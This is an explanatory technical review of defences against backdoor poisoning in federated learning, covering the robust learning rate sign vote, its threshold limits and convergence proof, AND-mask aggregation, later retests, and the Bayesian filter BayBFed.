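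When each client takes a single training step, its update points in the direction that reduces its loss. Reversing the averaged update for a parameter therefore moves the model in the direction that increases the average loss. If malicious clients dominate that average, the reversal moves the model away from the backdoor. The server doesn't identify the malicious clients, so it also reverses honest clients' contributions to a disputed parameter.

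RLR adjusts only the learning rate, so an operator can combine it with clipping, added noise or another averaging rule. It also needs only two totals, the sum of the signs and the weighted sum of the updates. In principle, clients could supply both through secure aggregation, but the server would then need some proof that each client's signs matched its update. FoolsGold cannot use secure aggregation because it compares individual clients' updates.

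### What the vote lets through

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, $\eta = 1$ and $\theta = 4$. For one parameter, four honest clients send +0.01, four send −0.01, and two malicious clients send +0.10. The signs split six to four, and this margin of 2 is below the threshold, so the server reverses the average update. The average is +0.02, so the parameter moves by −0.02, opposite to the direction the attackers pushed.

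Other splits turn out less well:

| Honest clients | Malicious clients | Size of vote | Average | Step under RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at +0.01, 4 at −0.01 | 2 at +0.10 | 2 | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| 6 at +0.01, 2 at −0.01 | 2 at +0.10 | 6 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| 8 at +0.01 | 2 at −0.10 | 6 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| 6 at +0.01, 4 at −0.01 | none | 2 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

When six of the eight honest clients send updates with the same sign as the attackers', the step of +0.024 passes the vote, and the two malicious clients contribute +0.020 of it. Because the vote counts only signs, while the size of the step depends on magnitudes, a modest majority of honest clients can let through a change that comes mostly from the attackers.

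The same mismatch can defeat a unanimous honest vote. If all eight honest clients send +0.01 and the two malicious clients send −0.10, the vote passes with a margin of 6, but the average is negative and the parameter moves in the attackers' direction. This happens because RLR checks whether the clients agree on a direction without checking that the step follows it. Clipping reduces this risk but does not remove it, because it limits the length of the whole update and an attacker can concentrate the update on a few parameters.

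RLR also has a drawback when nobody attacks. If honest clients split six to four, the server reverses the step that most of them voted for. If ten clients voted at random, the server would reverse about 66% of steps. If each independently had a 75% chance of voting in the same direction, it would still reverse about 22%.

The rule most impairs learning from rare data. In a language model, if only three of ten clients use a word and they fully agree on how to adjust its embedding, the vote is still only 3 and the server reverses their update. This would hinder a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, but also honest learning of rare words to the same degree.

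### Limits on the threshold

The choice of $\theta$ depends on how many malicious clients the operator expects. Let $n$ clients vote, $m$ of them malicious, and let $h$ be the net honest vote in the direction the attackers want. If all the malicious clients vote together, the total is $h + m$, and their step passes when

$$h + m \ge \theta$$

If $\theta$ is no larger than $m$, this holds even when $h = 0$, so the attackers can pass a step on which honest clients are evenly split. If $\theta > m$, they need more honest clients to support the step than oppose it.

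A high threshold creates a different weakness. Suppose all $n - m$ honest clients agree and every malicious client votes against them. The margin falls to $n - 2m$, and the server reverses the step unless $n - 2m \ge \theta$. Together, the two requirements are

$$m < \theta \le n - 2m$$

A whole number can satisfy both conditions only if fewer than a third of the voters are malicious ($n \ge 3m + 1$). With ten clients, two of them malicious, $\theta$ can be any whole number from 3 to 6.

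Ozdayi and colleagues give a wider range for $\theta$, from $m + 1$ to $n - m$. The upper limit is the vote when all honest clients agree and nobody opposes them. When $\theta$ is between $n - 2m$ and $n - m$, attackers can force a reversal with tiny updates. For example, with ten clients and $\theta = 8$, if eight honest clients send +0.01 and two malicious clients send −0.001, the vote is 6. The server therefore reverses the average of +0.0078, and the parameter moves in the attackers' direction even though their updates were a tenth the size of the honest ones.

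The thresholds that Ozdayi and colleagues used fit the narrower range until the malicious share becomes large:

| Clients voting | Malicious | $\theta$ used | Range $m+1$ to $n-2m$ | Range $m+1$ to $n-m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | about 3 | 7 | 4 to 27 | 4 to 30 |
| 40 | 8 | 12 | 9 to 24 | 9 to 32 |
| 40 | 12 | 16 | 13 to 16 | 13 to 28 |
| 40 | 16 | 20 | none | 17 to 24 |

With 16 malicious clients among 40, no threshold meets both requirements. Even at $\theta = 20$, the attackers could make the server reverse steps that all 24 honest clients agreed on. The attackers in those experiments did not try this and only trained on mislabelled pictures.

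Because the server samples clients at random, the number of malicious voters changes from round to round. In the row with 33 voters, the server draws them from a population that is 10% malicious, so seven or more will be malicious in about 4% of rounds. In those rounds $\theta = 7$ no longer exceeds $m$, which gives the attackers about 20 opportunities over 500 rounds.

### What the convergence theorem covers

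Ozdayi and colleagues also prove a theorem about training with RLR. It assumes that the probability of reversing any given parameter's step is at most $p_0$, with $p_0 < 0.25$. It also assumes that gradients change smoothly, at a rate no greater than $L$, that their noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that the expected length of each client's parameter list stays below $M$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ clients,

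$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(\hat w_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{\eta T}\big(f(\hat w_0) - f^*\big) + L^2M^2 + \frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{n}$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the clients' joint loss $f$, and it approaches zero as training settles. On the right, $\hat w_t$ is the average of the clients' models and $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the last term shrinks with a smaller learning rate or more clients.

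The middle term, $L^2M^2$, is large and never shrinks. If some model of length at most $M$ has a zero gradient, smoothness alone limits the squared gradient of every model within that length limit to $4L^2M^2$, whatever rule the server uses. The theorem therefore improves on a bound that requires no training by at most a factor of four, and it does not show that training with RLR converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

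The 25% condition is also demanding. By the calculation above, ten clients with $\theta = 4$ would meet it only if each had roughly a 75% chance of voting the common way on every parameter. Ozdayi and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when attackers are a minority and honest clients agree often enough. Such agreement is least likely with non-IID data.

The proof has gaps too. It works through only the case in which the server reverses all parameters or none, and contains only a claim that the mixed case follows in the same way. Its last step discards a term multiplied by $1 - 4p_0 - L\eta$, which is valid only if $\eta \le (1 - 4p_0)/L$, but the theorem allows rates up to $(1 - p_0)/L$. The proof also assumes that the sign of a gradient entry is independent of its size. This fails, for example, when two malicious clients always send +0.10 while honest clients send ±0.01.

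Even a flawless convergence proof would not show that RLR removes backdoors, because a backdoored model that performs well on ordinary data can also have a gradient near zero. The evidence for RLR as a defence therefore comes from its experiments.

### Zeroing disputed parameters

The server could also leave a disputed parameter where it is. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, do this with an AND-mask, which sets the step to zero unless

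$$\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{k} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta^k_i)\right| > \tau$$

For each parameter that passes, the server uses a trimmed mean instead of the ordinary average. It sorts the clients' values, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest.

They object that RLR's reversal can help an attacker whose attempt has failed. For example, if a malicious client sends −0.1 for a disputed parameter but the average is still +0.5, RLR changes the average to −0.5. This moves the parameter much further in the attacker's direction than the attack itself did, whereas the mask sets the update to zero.

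Trimming deals with the mismatch between signs and magnitudes. In the ten-client example with $\tau = 0.3$, trimming drops two values from each end. When the honest clients split six to two and the attackers send +0.10, this removes both malicious values and the step is +0.01, compared with +0.024 under RLR. When all eight honest clients send +0.01 and the attackers send −0.10, the step is again +0.01, in the honest clients' direction. When the honest clients split evenly, there is no step, so the mask does not undo any part of a backdoor already in the model.

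Wang, Koyejo and colleagues argue that signs matter most where the loss is flat, so that changing a parameter hardly affects honest clients' errors. Honest updates there are small, and an attacker can easily outweigh them. The researchers count how many honest clients would have to vote the wrong way because of noise before the attackers could succeed. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, $\tau = 0.2$ and a quarter of the values trimmed from each end, the count is two for the trimmed mean alone and nine with the mask. Their probabilities for these counts are less reliable, because the printed formula omits the binomial coefficients and can give values above 1.

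Wang, Koyejo and colleagues tested the method on edge-case backdoors, with malicious clients present throughout training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 71.7% under plain averaging to 0.1%, while main-task accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.7%. On a phishing-email classifier, the success rate fell from 99.9% to zero. The method worked less well on tweet sentiment, where it cut the success rate from 44.0% to 29.6%, compared with 9.5% for an unattacked model, and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.7%. They suggest that this is because sentiment depends on whole sentences, so clients have fewer features in common.

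These results do not show that zeroing is better than reversing. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 65.5% of the time against the mask alone and 51.2% against the trimmed mean alone, so the defence needed both. Against RLR without trimming, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, less often than against the mask alone. Reversing may have removed some of the backdoor that zeroing left in place, but the two rules may also have used thresholds of different strictness. A fairer comparison would pair RLR with the same trimmed mean.

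### Later uses of the sign vote

Newer defences tend to filter clients before averaging their updates, and *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main direction of research. Two of these defences still use the signs of the updates.

Wilkerson and colleagues filter clients before applying RLR. The server checks only the biases of the model's last layer, one number per class. It discards clients whose changes to these numbers have unusual extremes or an unusual spread, and applies RLR to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients and a small network, this hybrid reached a main-task accuracy of 74.2% and an attack success rate of 7.3%. RLR alone had a lower attack success rate, 3.6%, but its accuracy was only 54.1%. The hybrid's advantage was clearest on Federated EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, where it kept the attack success rate to 1.5% and RLR alone failed.

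The filter keeps only clients whose largest bias change is below the median, so at most five of ten clients vote. With $\theta = 4$, five voters would all have to agree for the server to take a normal step. Wilkerson and colleagues state the thresholds by the number of clients in the round, so it is unclear whether the hybrid uses a lower threshold after filtering.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses signs to score clients rather than steps. The server keeps recent sign vectors for the whole federation and for each client, and measures how well each client's signs match the global ones. It compares only the parameters that the client changed most, so thousands of negligible changes cannot mask a few large ones. A client with rare but honest data may still score badly, because its largest changes are the least likely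 to match other clients' changes.

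## How the robust learning rate has performed in tests

Ozdayi and colleagues found in their tests that RLR almost eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy only slightly. A later test on Fashion-MNIST had the same result. On harder images, other researchers have found that RLR either greatly reduces accuracy or fails to remove the backdoor.

### The original experiments

All the tests used the kind of attack in the sandal example, in which malicious clients train on mislabelled pictures and do not scale their updates. In the main tests, 10% of the clients were malicious.

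In the Fashion-MNIST test, every client received an equal random share of the images. The non-IID test used Federated EMNIST, with its 3,383 writers as clients. The server sampled 33 of them in each of 500 rounds, with θ = 7. On CIFAR-10, all 40 clients took part in each of 100 rounds, with θ = 8, and the attackers tried to make the model classify images of dogs marked with a plus sign as horses. Ozdayi and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test once with the whole plus sign and once with the sign split into four lines, one for each malicious client.

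| Test | Attack success, no attacker | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, RLR | Accuracy under attack, FedAvg | Accuracy under attack, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Federated EMNIST | 21.1% | 99.3% | 3.4% | 98.5% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whole trigger | 6.6% | 88.6% | 9.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, split trigger | 6.3% | 61.7% | 8.5% | 76.6% | 71.8% |

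On CIFAR-10, even an unattacked model misclassified more than 6% of the triggered dogs as horses, so RLR left little of the backdoor's effect. On Federated EMNIST, RLR lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, which more than tripled the share of ordinary digits that the model misread, from 1.5% to 5.2%. RLR lowered accuracy by 4.8 points with the split trigger and 1.9 points with the whole trigger, even though the split trigger was the weaker attack before RLR was applied.

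The rival defences all did much worse than the robust learning rate. On Fashion-MNIST, FoolsGold, the median, sign aggregation, and clipping with noise all left attack success at 99.5% or more. On Federated EMNIST, the median did best of the rivals, with attack success at 82.3%.

### Other triggers and averaging rules

In an appendix, Ozdayi and colleagues repeated the Fashion-MNIST and Federated EMNIST tests with a square, a copyright logo and an Apple logo as triggers. They tried 16 combinations of clipping and noise for each trigger. On Fashion-MNIST, RLR kept attack success below 10% in 63 of 64 runs. The exception was the copyright logo with neither clipping nor noise. The backdoor succeeded 98.7% of the time in that run, compared with 98% without RLR. Adding the smallest amount of noise, or clipping alone at any limit they tried, reduced the rate to 0.1% or less. The appendix gives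 only one figure for each setting, so the 98.7% could be a misprint or a real failure of the defence.

Federated EMNIST provides less evidence than it appears to. The figures printed for the square trigger are identical to those for Fashion-MNIST, apparently by mistake. With the other three triggers, attack success was 0% in 47 of 48 runs and 28.4% in the remaining one. The 21.1% baseline in the main results is also doubtful, because the appendix reports 0% for an unattacked model with the same plus-sign trigger.

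An operator can combine RLR with any aggregation rule, but the combination does not always stop the backdoor. With sign aggregation on Fashion-MNIST, the plus-sign backdoor still succeeded 92.1% of the time in the best setting that included RLR. With the median, the backdoor's lowest success rate on the same task was 10.5%, using clipping and heavy noise without RLR.

### More malicious clients

Ozdayi and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, with 40 clients voting. RLR kept attack success at 0% at every share tested, but accuracy fell steeply. A higher threshold requires broader agreement, so the server reverses more of the steps that most honest clients voted for.

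| Malicious clients | θ | Smallest majority that passes | Limit $n - 2m$ | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (20%) | 12 | 26 to 14 | 24 | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 12 (30%) | 16 | 28 to 12 | 16 | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 16 (40%) | 20 | 30 to 10 | 8 | 92.7% | 82.5% |

Only the third threshold is above the limit $n - 2m$, so at that threshold the 16 malicious clients could have blocked steps that all 24 honest clients supported. The 0% attack success in that row holds only for attackers who do not try this.

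On Federated EMNIST, Ozdayi and colleagues switched RLR on only towards the end of training, because this worked much better as the malicious share grew. With 20% malicious clients and θ = 17, attack success was 4.3%, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 90.7%. With 30% and 40% malicious clients, they used thresholds of 22 and 27, which they acknowledge may have been higher than necessary. If the server still sampled 33 clients per round, θ = 27 required a majority of at least 30 to 3. About 13 of those clients would have been malicious, so no step could pass without at least ten of their votes.

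### Switching RLR on late

RLR slows training, so Ozdayi and colleagues tested whether a server could train normally at first and remove the backdoor afterwards. On Fashion-MNIST, the server switched RLR on in round 41, when accuracy had passed 93% and attack success was 100%. By round 124 attack success was 0% and accuracy was 93.1%.

On Federated EMNIST, the server made the switch when accuracy passed 97%. With θ = 7, attack success dropped from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by round 500. With θ = 8, attack success ended at 1.4% and accuracy at 93.4%.

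Raising θ from 7 to 8 in practice raises the required margin from 7 to 9, because the sum of 33 votes of +1 or −1 is always odd unless some client leaves the parameter exactly unchanged. The smallest majority that passes rises from 20 votes against 13 to 21 against 12. The higher threshold also leaves more room for rounds that happen to sample many malicious clients. Eight or more of the 33 voters are malicious in only about 1.4% of rounds, compared with 4% for seven or more.

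It is less clear why θ = 7 was enough when RLR ran from the first round. Honest clients may agree less once the model is nearly trained, because the small changes they still make depend more on their own data. The attackers' votes would then have more influence.

### Evidence about the mechanism

Ozdayi and colleagues argue that RLR works because it lets honest clients outweigh the attackers on the parameters that matter for the backdoor. To check this, after every round they identified the 100 parameters most important for giving triggered pictures the attacker's label and the 100 most important for giving them the true label. They ranked the parameters by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in a parameter. They then recorded whether the server had moved each selected parameter normally or in reverse, and calculated the honest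 clients' net influence.

Net influence was positive under RLR, but under FedAvg it soon turned negative and the model learned the backdoor. This agrees with their explanation, although they describe net influence as only loosely correlated with the model's error on the backdoor task.

Ozdayi and colleagues also mapped which pixels determined each model's answer for a picture of a sandal with the trigger, a plus sign, added. The model trained with FedAvg relied almost entirely on the plus sign, while the one trained with RLR relied more on the shoe. They had chosen a picture that the RLR model classified correctly and the FedAvg model did not, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

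An attacker might try to get around RLR's reversal of malicious steps by sending updates that are already reversed. Ozdayi and colleagues tested this in a final experiment by having the malicious clients negate their loss function, so that training made their models worse at the attackers' task. The attack failed, with success rates of 0.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on Federated EMNIST, because RLR reverses the average on disputed parameters, not individual updates. However, the malicious updates became so large that the server had to clip them to stop the model from diverging. Accuracy was 90.8% and 92.2%, respectively, a little lower than in the ordinary attack, which was tested with the same clipping limits and some added noise.

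### Later retests

Four later papers compared RLR with their own methods. Wilkerson and colleagues stayed closest to the original test, using the same plus-sign attack and the thresholds of 4, 7 and 8. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) introduced a defence that checks for unusually uniform behaviour inside clients' models. Its tests used ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, trained for 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 before the attack began.

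The tests in *FedBAP* also used ResNet-18, and the server again sampled ten of 100 clients per round. However, training started from scratch and lasted 200 rounds. A separate test on Fashion-MNIST lasted 100 rounds, and 30% of its clients were malicious. In the Venomancer experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, four of the 20 clients in every round were malicious.

The table gives results for IID data, except in the last two rows. The *FedBAP* test on Fashion-MNIST appears to have used that paper's default split, which is non-IID. All the triggers except Venomancer's are fixed patterns.

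| Test | Malicious share | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, RLR | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkerson and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Wilkerson and colleagues, CIFAR-10, small network | 10% | 91.0% | 3.6% | 79.5% | 54.1% |
| Wilkerson and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 10% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 85.1% | 57.5% |
| Obioma and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
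| *FedBAP*, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.1% | 71.6% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| *FedBAP*, Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 99.9% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 20% of each round | 88.1% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 56.6% |

#### Accuracy on harder data

The first row confirms the original Fashion-MNIST result. But on CIFAR-10, RLR lowered accuracy by more than 25 points in Wilkerson and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.9 points in Ozdayi and colleagues' tests.

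The number of clients voting may explain much of this. In the original test, 40 clients voted with θ = 8, so a majority of 24 to 16, or 60%, was enough to avoid a reversal. Wilkerson and colleagues used ten clients and θ = 4, which requires 7 to 3, or 70%. If each client independently had a 65% chance of voting for the more common direction, the server would reverse about 20% of steps with 40 clients and 46% with ten. Their Fashion-MNIST test also used ten clients and θ = 4 but lost less than a point, perhaps because honest clients agree more on an easier task.

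Wilkerson and colleagues ran one test with 40 clients and a split trigger, which could have settled the matter. However, the accuracy (71.8%) and attack success rate (8.5%) they report for RLR are identical to those in the original paper, while their FedAvg figures differ. The RLR figures may therefore not come from a new run.

Obioma and colleagues found that, without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.7% with FedAvg and 79.3% with RLR. Under attack, RLR lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 45.4% to 32.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. It kept attack success below 0.5% on both datasets.

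They also provide the cleanest evidence on unequal data, because only the split of the data changed. Ten clients took part in every round, as a group of hospitals might. RLR lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 79.3% with IID data, and from 85.7% to 59.9% with non-IID data. Attack success under RLR hardly changed, at 2.4% and 3.4%. Unequal data thus made the defence reduce accuracy much more, as one would expect if honest clients disagree more often and the server reverses more of their steps.

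#### Thresholds too low for the number of attackers

When Wilkerson and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 30% on Federated EMNIST, the attack success rate against RLR rose from 0.16% to 99.89%. They give θ = 7 for this dataset and mention no higher value for the 30% test, although about ten of the 33 clients in an average round would be malicious, enough to get disputed steps past the threshold. For an average round, θ would have to be between 11 and 13.

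Even with 10% malicious clients, Wilkerson and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 94.8% in the original study. They trained for 200 rounds instead of 500, and a defence that slows training looks worse in a shorter test.

In the Venomancer experiment, Nguyen and colleagues set θ = 2. They state that they took default settings from the original papers, but Ozdayi and colleagues never used a threshold below 4. With four malicious clients among 20, a suitable threshold is from 5 to 12. The sum of 20 votes is even, so θ = 2 reverses a step only when the vote is tied 10 to 10. Four malicious clients who vote together need only seven of the 16 honest clients to vote with them for a step in their direction to go through. The 71.6% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of how RLR would perform against Venomancer with a proper threshold. A higher threshold might also have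 reduced accuracy further.

The Fashion-MNIST test in *FedBAP* was difficult for RLR at any threshold. With ten clients in a round and three of them malicious on average, θ = 4 is the only value that satisfies both limits. But with random sampling, about 35% of rounds would include four or more malicious clients, who could then get disputed steps accepted.

That test covered three attacks: BadNets, which uses a fixed patch; A3FL, which tunes its trigger to the changing model; and CerP, in which malicious clients collude. Average attack success over the last rounds was 86.7% for BadNets and A3FL and 80.0% for CerP, with peaks of 99.99% or 100%. The backdoor may have worked in some rounds and failed in others. For example, full success in four rounds out of five and none in the fifth would average 80%.

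#### Two similar tests that disagree

Obioma and colleagues' results for RLR on CIFAR-10 differ from those in *FedBAP*. Both tested BadNets on IID data with ResNet-18 and 10% malicious clients, so the malicious share cannot explain the difference. RLR cut attack success to 2.2% in one test and 71.6% in the other. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the test where RLR protected better, compared with less than 5 in the other.

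A lower threshold in the *FedBAP* test would produce this pattern, because the server would reverse fewer steps, both honest and malicious. This is a guess, since the paper gives no value for θ. In the paper's description, the server only shrinks disputed steps instead of reversing them. The model would then lose less accuracy, but an existing backdoor would stay largely in place. The server may not have worked as described, since the experiments used RLR code from an earlier paper.

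Training also differed. Clients in the *FedBAP* test used a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate Obioma and colleagues used, and the model had not been trained before the attack began. A comparison that changed only θ could separate these explanations, but neither paper reports one for RLR.

#### Model size and type of attack

The retests with weak results mostly used much larger networks than the original Fashion-MNIST and Federated EMNIST tests, where the network had about 1.2 million parameters. A large network may have more parameters that hardly affect the main task, and a few attackers can decide the vote on those parameters, but the evidence for this explanation is slight. Wilkerson and colleagues lost about as much accuracy with a network of some 540,000 parameters as with ResNet-9. On non-IID CIFAR-10, *FedBAP* reports that BadNets succeeded 70.3% of the time against RLR with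 ResNet-18 and 38.3% with VGG-19, another large network. But BadNets also succeeded less often against plain FedAvg with VGG-19 (60.2%) than with ResNet-18 (97.9%).

The type of attack mattered more. Obioma and colleagues found that RLR limited the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4.2% for Neurotoxin and 2.8% for an edge-case backdoor, although both attacks are designed to conflict less with honest updates. In the earlier test by Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, an edge-case backdoor succeeded 45.0% of the time against RLR. Malicious clients were present throughout training in that test, whereas Obioma and colleagues ran the attack for only 100 rounds, on a model that had already learned the main task.

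*FedBAP* tests RLR against an attack that poisons only the few layers most important to the backdoor. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RLR cut the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 3.6%. On IID data with VGG-19, the attack still succeeded 87.8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLR works best when honest clients have similar data.

The two papers that disagree about BadNets both found that RLR failed to stop A3FL. Obioma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 92.5% with FedAvg and 92.4% with RLR, while RLR lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 75.3%. In the *FedBAP* tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, A3FL succeeded at least 97.6% of the time against RLR with every network and data split.

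## How the Bayesian filter BayBFed works

BayBFed tries to identify the malicious clients, which RLR does not. In every round it scores each client, removes those with suspicious scores, and applies FedAvg to the rest. In *BayBFed*, Kumari, Rieger and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier defences are unreliable because they work directly on clients' weights, which depend on each client's data and on the attacker's tactics. They first turn the weights into a probability distribution, which they expect to reflect every change that local training made, whatever the tactics.

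Kumari and colleagues presented BayBFed at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023. A January 2023 preprint gives the formulas and two algorithms, which differ from the statistical theory behind them in several places and from the paper's own description in one important place.

### Learning from yes-or-no outcomes

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing new data. The posterior is the distribution that results from updating the prior with that data.

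A common prior for a coin's unknown chance of landing heads is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has a mean of a/(a + b). After n tosses with s heads, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), so updating the distribution only requires counting heads and tails. Statisticians call the Beta distribution conjugate to the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no outcome, because the posterior has the same form as the prior.

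With a = 2 and b = 3, the prior mean is 0.4. Eight heads in ten tosses give Beta(10, 5), with a mean of 0.67. The same calculation works with the concentration $c = a + b$, which acts like a number of earlier tosses, and the prior mean $h$:

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{c}{c+n}\,h + \frac{1}{c+n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The prior has a weight of 5/15 in the result, and the ten tosses together have a weight of 10/15.

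The Beta process extends this to an unlimited number of coins by supplying a probability for each one (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2011, *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*). A Bernoulli process then tosses every coin once and produces a list of ones and zeros. In a collection of documents, for instance, each coin could stand for a word, and each list would record which words one document contains.

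A Beta process has a concentration $c$ and a base measure $B_0$, which do the jobs of $c$ and $h$ in the coin example. After someone has observed $n$ lists, $X_1$ to $X_n$, the posterior is another Beta process. Yue (2007), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, a set of lecture notes, gives it as

$$B \mid X_{1:n} \sim \mathrm{BP}\left(c+n,\; \frac{c}{c+n}B_0 + \frac{1}{c+n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right)$$

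*Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process* (Thibaux and Jordan, 2007) arranges Beta processes in a hierarchy and applies them to sorting documents. One shared process serves as the starting point for several others, so each category of document can have its own word probabilities without starting from nothing. BayBFed uses the same arrangement, with clients in place of categories.

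### Clustering without a fixed number of clusters

Unlike many clustering methods, the Chinese restaurant process doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It is named after an analogy in which customers enter a restaurant with endless tables, and each table is a cluster. A new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, $\alpha$. If six people sit at one table and three at another, and $\alpha = 1$, the next customer has a 60% chance of joining the larger table, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one, and a 10% chance of starting a new one.

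*Power-up*, a neuroscience paper that uses this clustering method, explains that a small $\alpha$ favours existing clusters and that large clusters tend to grow larger.

To cluster real data, statisticians also consider how well a data point fits each table. If a new point fits a table of three ten times as well as a table of six, it is five times as likely to join the table of three, since 3 × 10 is five times 6 × 1. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains that this approach infers the number of clusters from the data.

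### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it first forms their average, $m = (p + q)/2$, and then compares each of them with it:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and their order doesn't matter. With natural logarithms, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have a divergence of about 0.10. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two distributions that never produce the same outcome.

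### One model's path through the server

Kumari and colleagues use the term "client update" for the whole model a client returns, not for its difference from the shared model. Let $w$ be the shared model that the server sent out and $w^k$ the model that client $k$ returns, with $l$ parameters $w^k_1, \dots, w^k_l$. The server handles it as follows:

1. Before training starts, the server sets up a baseline prior with a concentration of 5. The base measure $H$ is a normal distribution with the mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the initial model's weights. Each client in the first round starts from this $H$ and gets its own concentration $c_k$, which the server draws at random from a Poisson process with parameter 5.
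2. When client $k$ returns its model, the server calculates a posterior, which gives new values for $c_k$ and $H_k$. These become the client's prior for the next round.
3. The server computes the cosine similarity between the returned model and the shared one, $\cos(w^k, w)$, and adds that number to every weight: $u^k_j = w^k_j + \cos(w^k, w)$.
4. It multiplies the same cosine by the distance between the two models. The product, $\sigma_k = \lVert w^k - w\rVert_2 \cos(w^k, w)$, serves as the "measurement error" of the client's model.
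5. From the shifted weights and $H_k$, it computes a distribution $p$ for the client. It also computes a distribution $q$ for every existing cluster of clients and for one possible new cluster.
6. It calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and each $q$. The largest value is the client's score, and the client joins the cluster that produced it.
7. It updates the mean and spread of that cluster.
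8. Once every client has a score, the server removes the suspicious ones and averages the remaining models, giving each the same weight.

Because each client's posterior becomes its next prior, the server also has to recognise the same client from one round to the next.

The general form of the posterior in step 2 and of the cluster update in step 7 comes from Bayesian theory. Kumari and colleagues found most of the rest by trial. They call the starting concentration of 5 a random choice, and they found the formulas for the shifted weights and the measurement error through experiments. They based both rules for removing clients on patterns they saw in the scores. They explain the choice of the largest divergence with a plot of the $p$ and $q$ values they observed.

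BayBFed's evidence is experimental, like RLR's. That is acceptable, but it means the theory behind the Beta process gives no assurance that BayBFed will work on a new dataset or against a new attack.

### What the posterior keeps of a model

The printed posterior for client $k$ is

$$A_k \mid w^k \sim \mathrm{BP}\left(c_k+l,\; \frac{c_k}{c_k+l}H_k + \frac{1}{c_k\,l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} w^k_j\right)$$

where $A_k$ is the client's Beta process. The sum divided by $l$ is the mean of the client's weights, and nothing else about the model enters the new base measure. If an attacker raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, the base measure stays the same. It would also stay the same if someone shuffled all the weights at random, which would ruin the network.

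Kumari and colleagues count the use of a sum as a strength, because a sum does not depend on order. The theory requires exchangeable observations, such as tosses of one coin, whose order makes no difference to their joint probability. But a network's weights are not exchangeable, because a weight's position determines what it does. The posterior was supposed to reflect every adjustment a client made, but it discards almost all of them.

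#### Real numbers in place of yes-or-no outcomes

A Bernoulli process produces ones and zeros, which add up to a count of successes. A network's weights are positive and negative fractions, so their sum is not a count. It can also be negative, although Broderick and colleagues define the base measure of a Beta process as non-negative.

Another reading fits the theory better. Kumari and colleagues say that the Bernoulli process shows whether a client's model will have a particular value. Each possible value would then be a coin flip, and a whole model would be a single draw that records which values occur in it. The posterior would gain a spike at each of those values, so it would preserve the spread of the weights as well as their mean, though still not their positions. With one draw, $n$ would be 1, and a prior with $c = 5$ would keep five-sixths of its influence. The printed formula instead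 adds up the values and counts every parameter as a separate draw.

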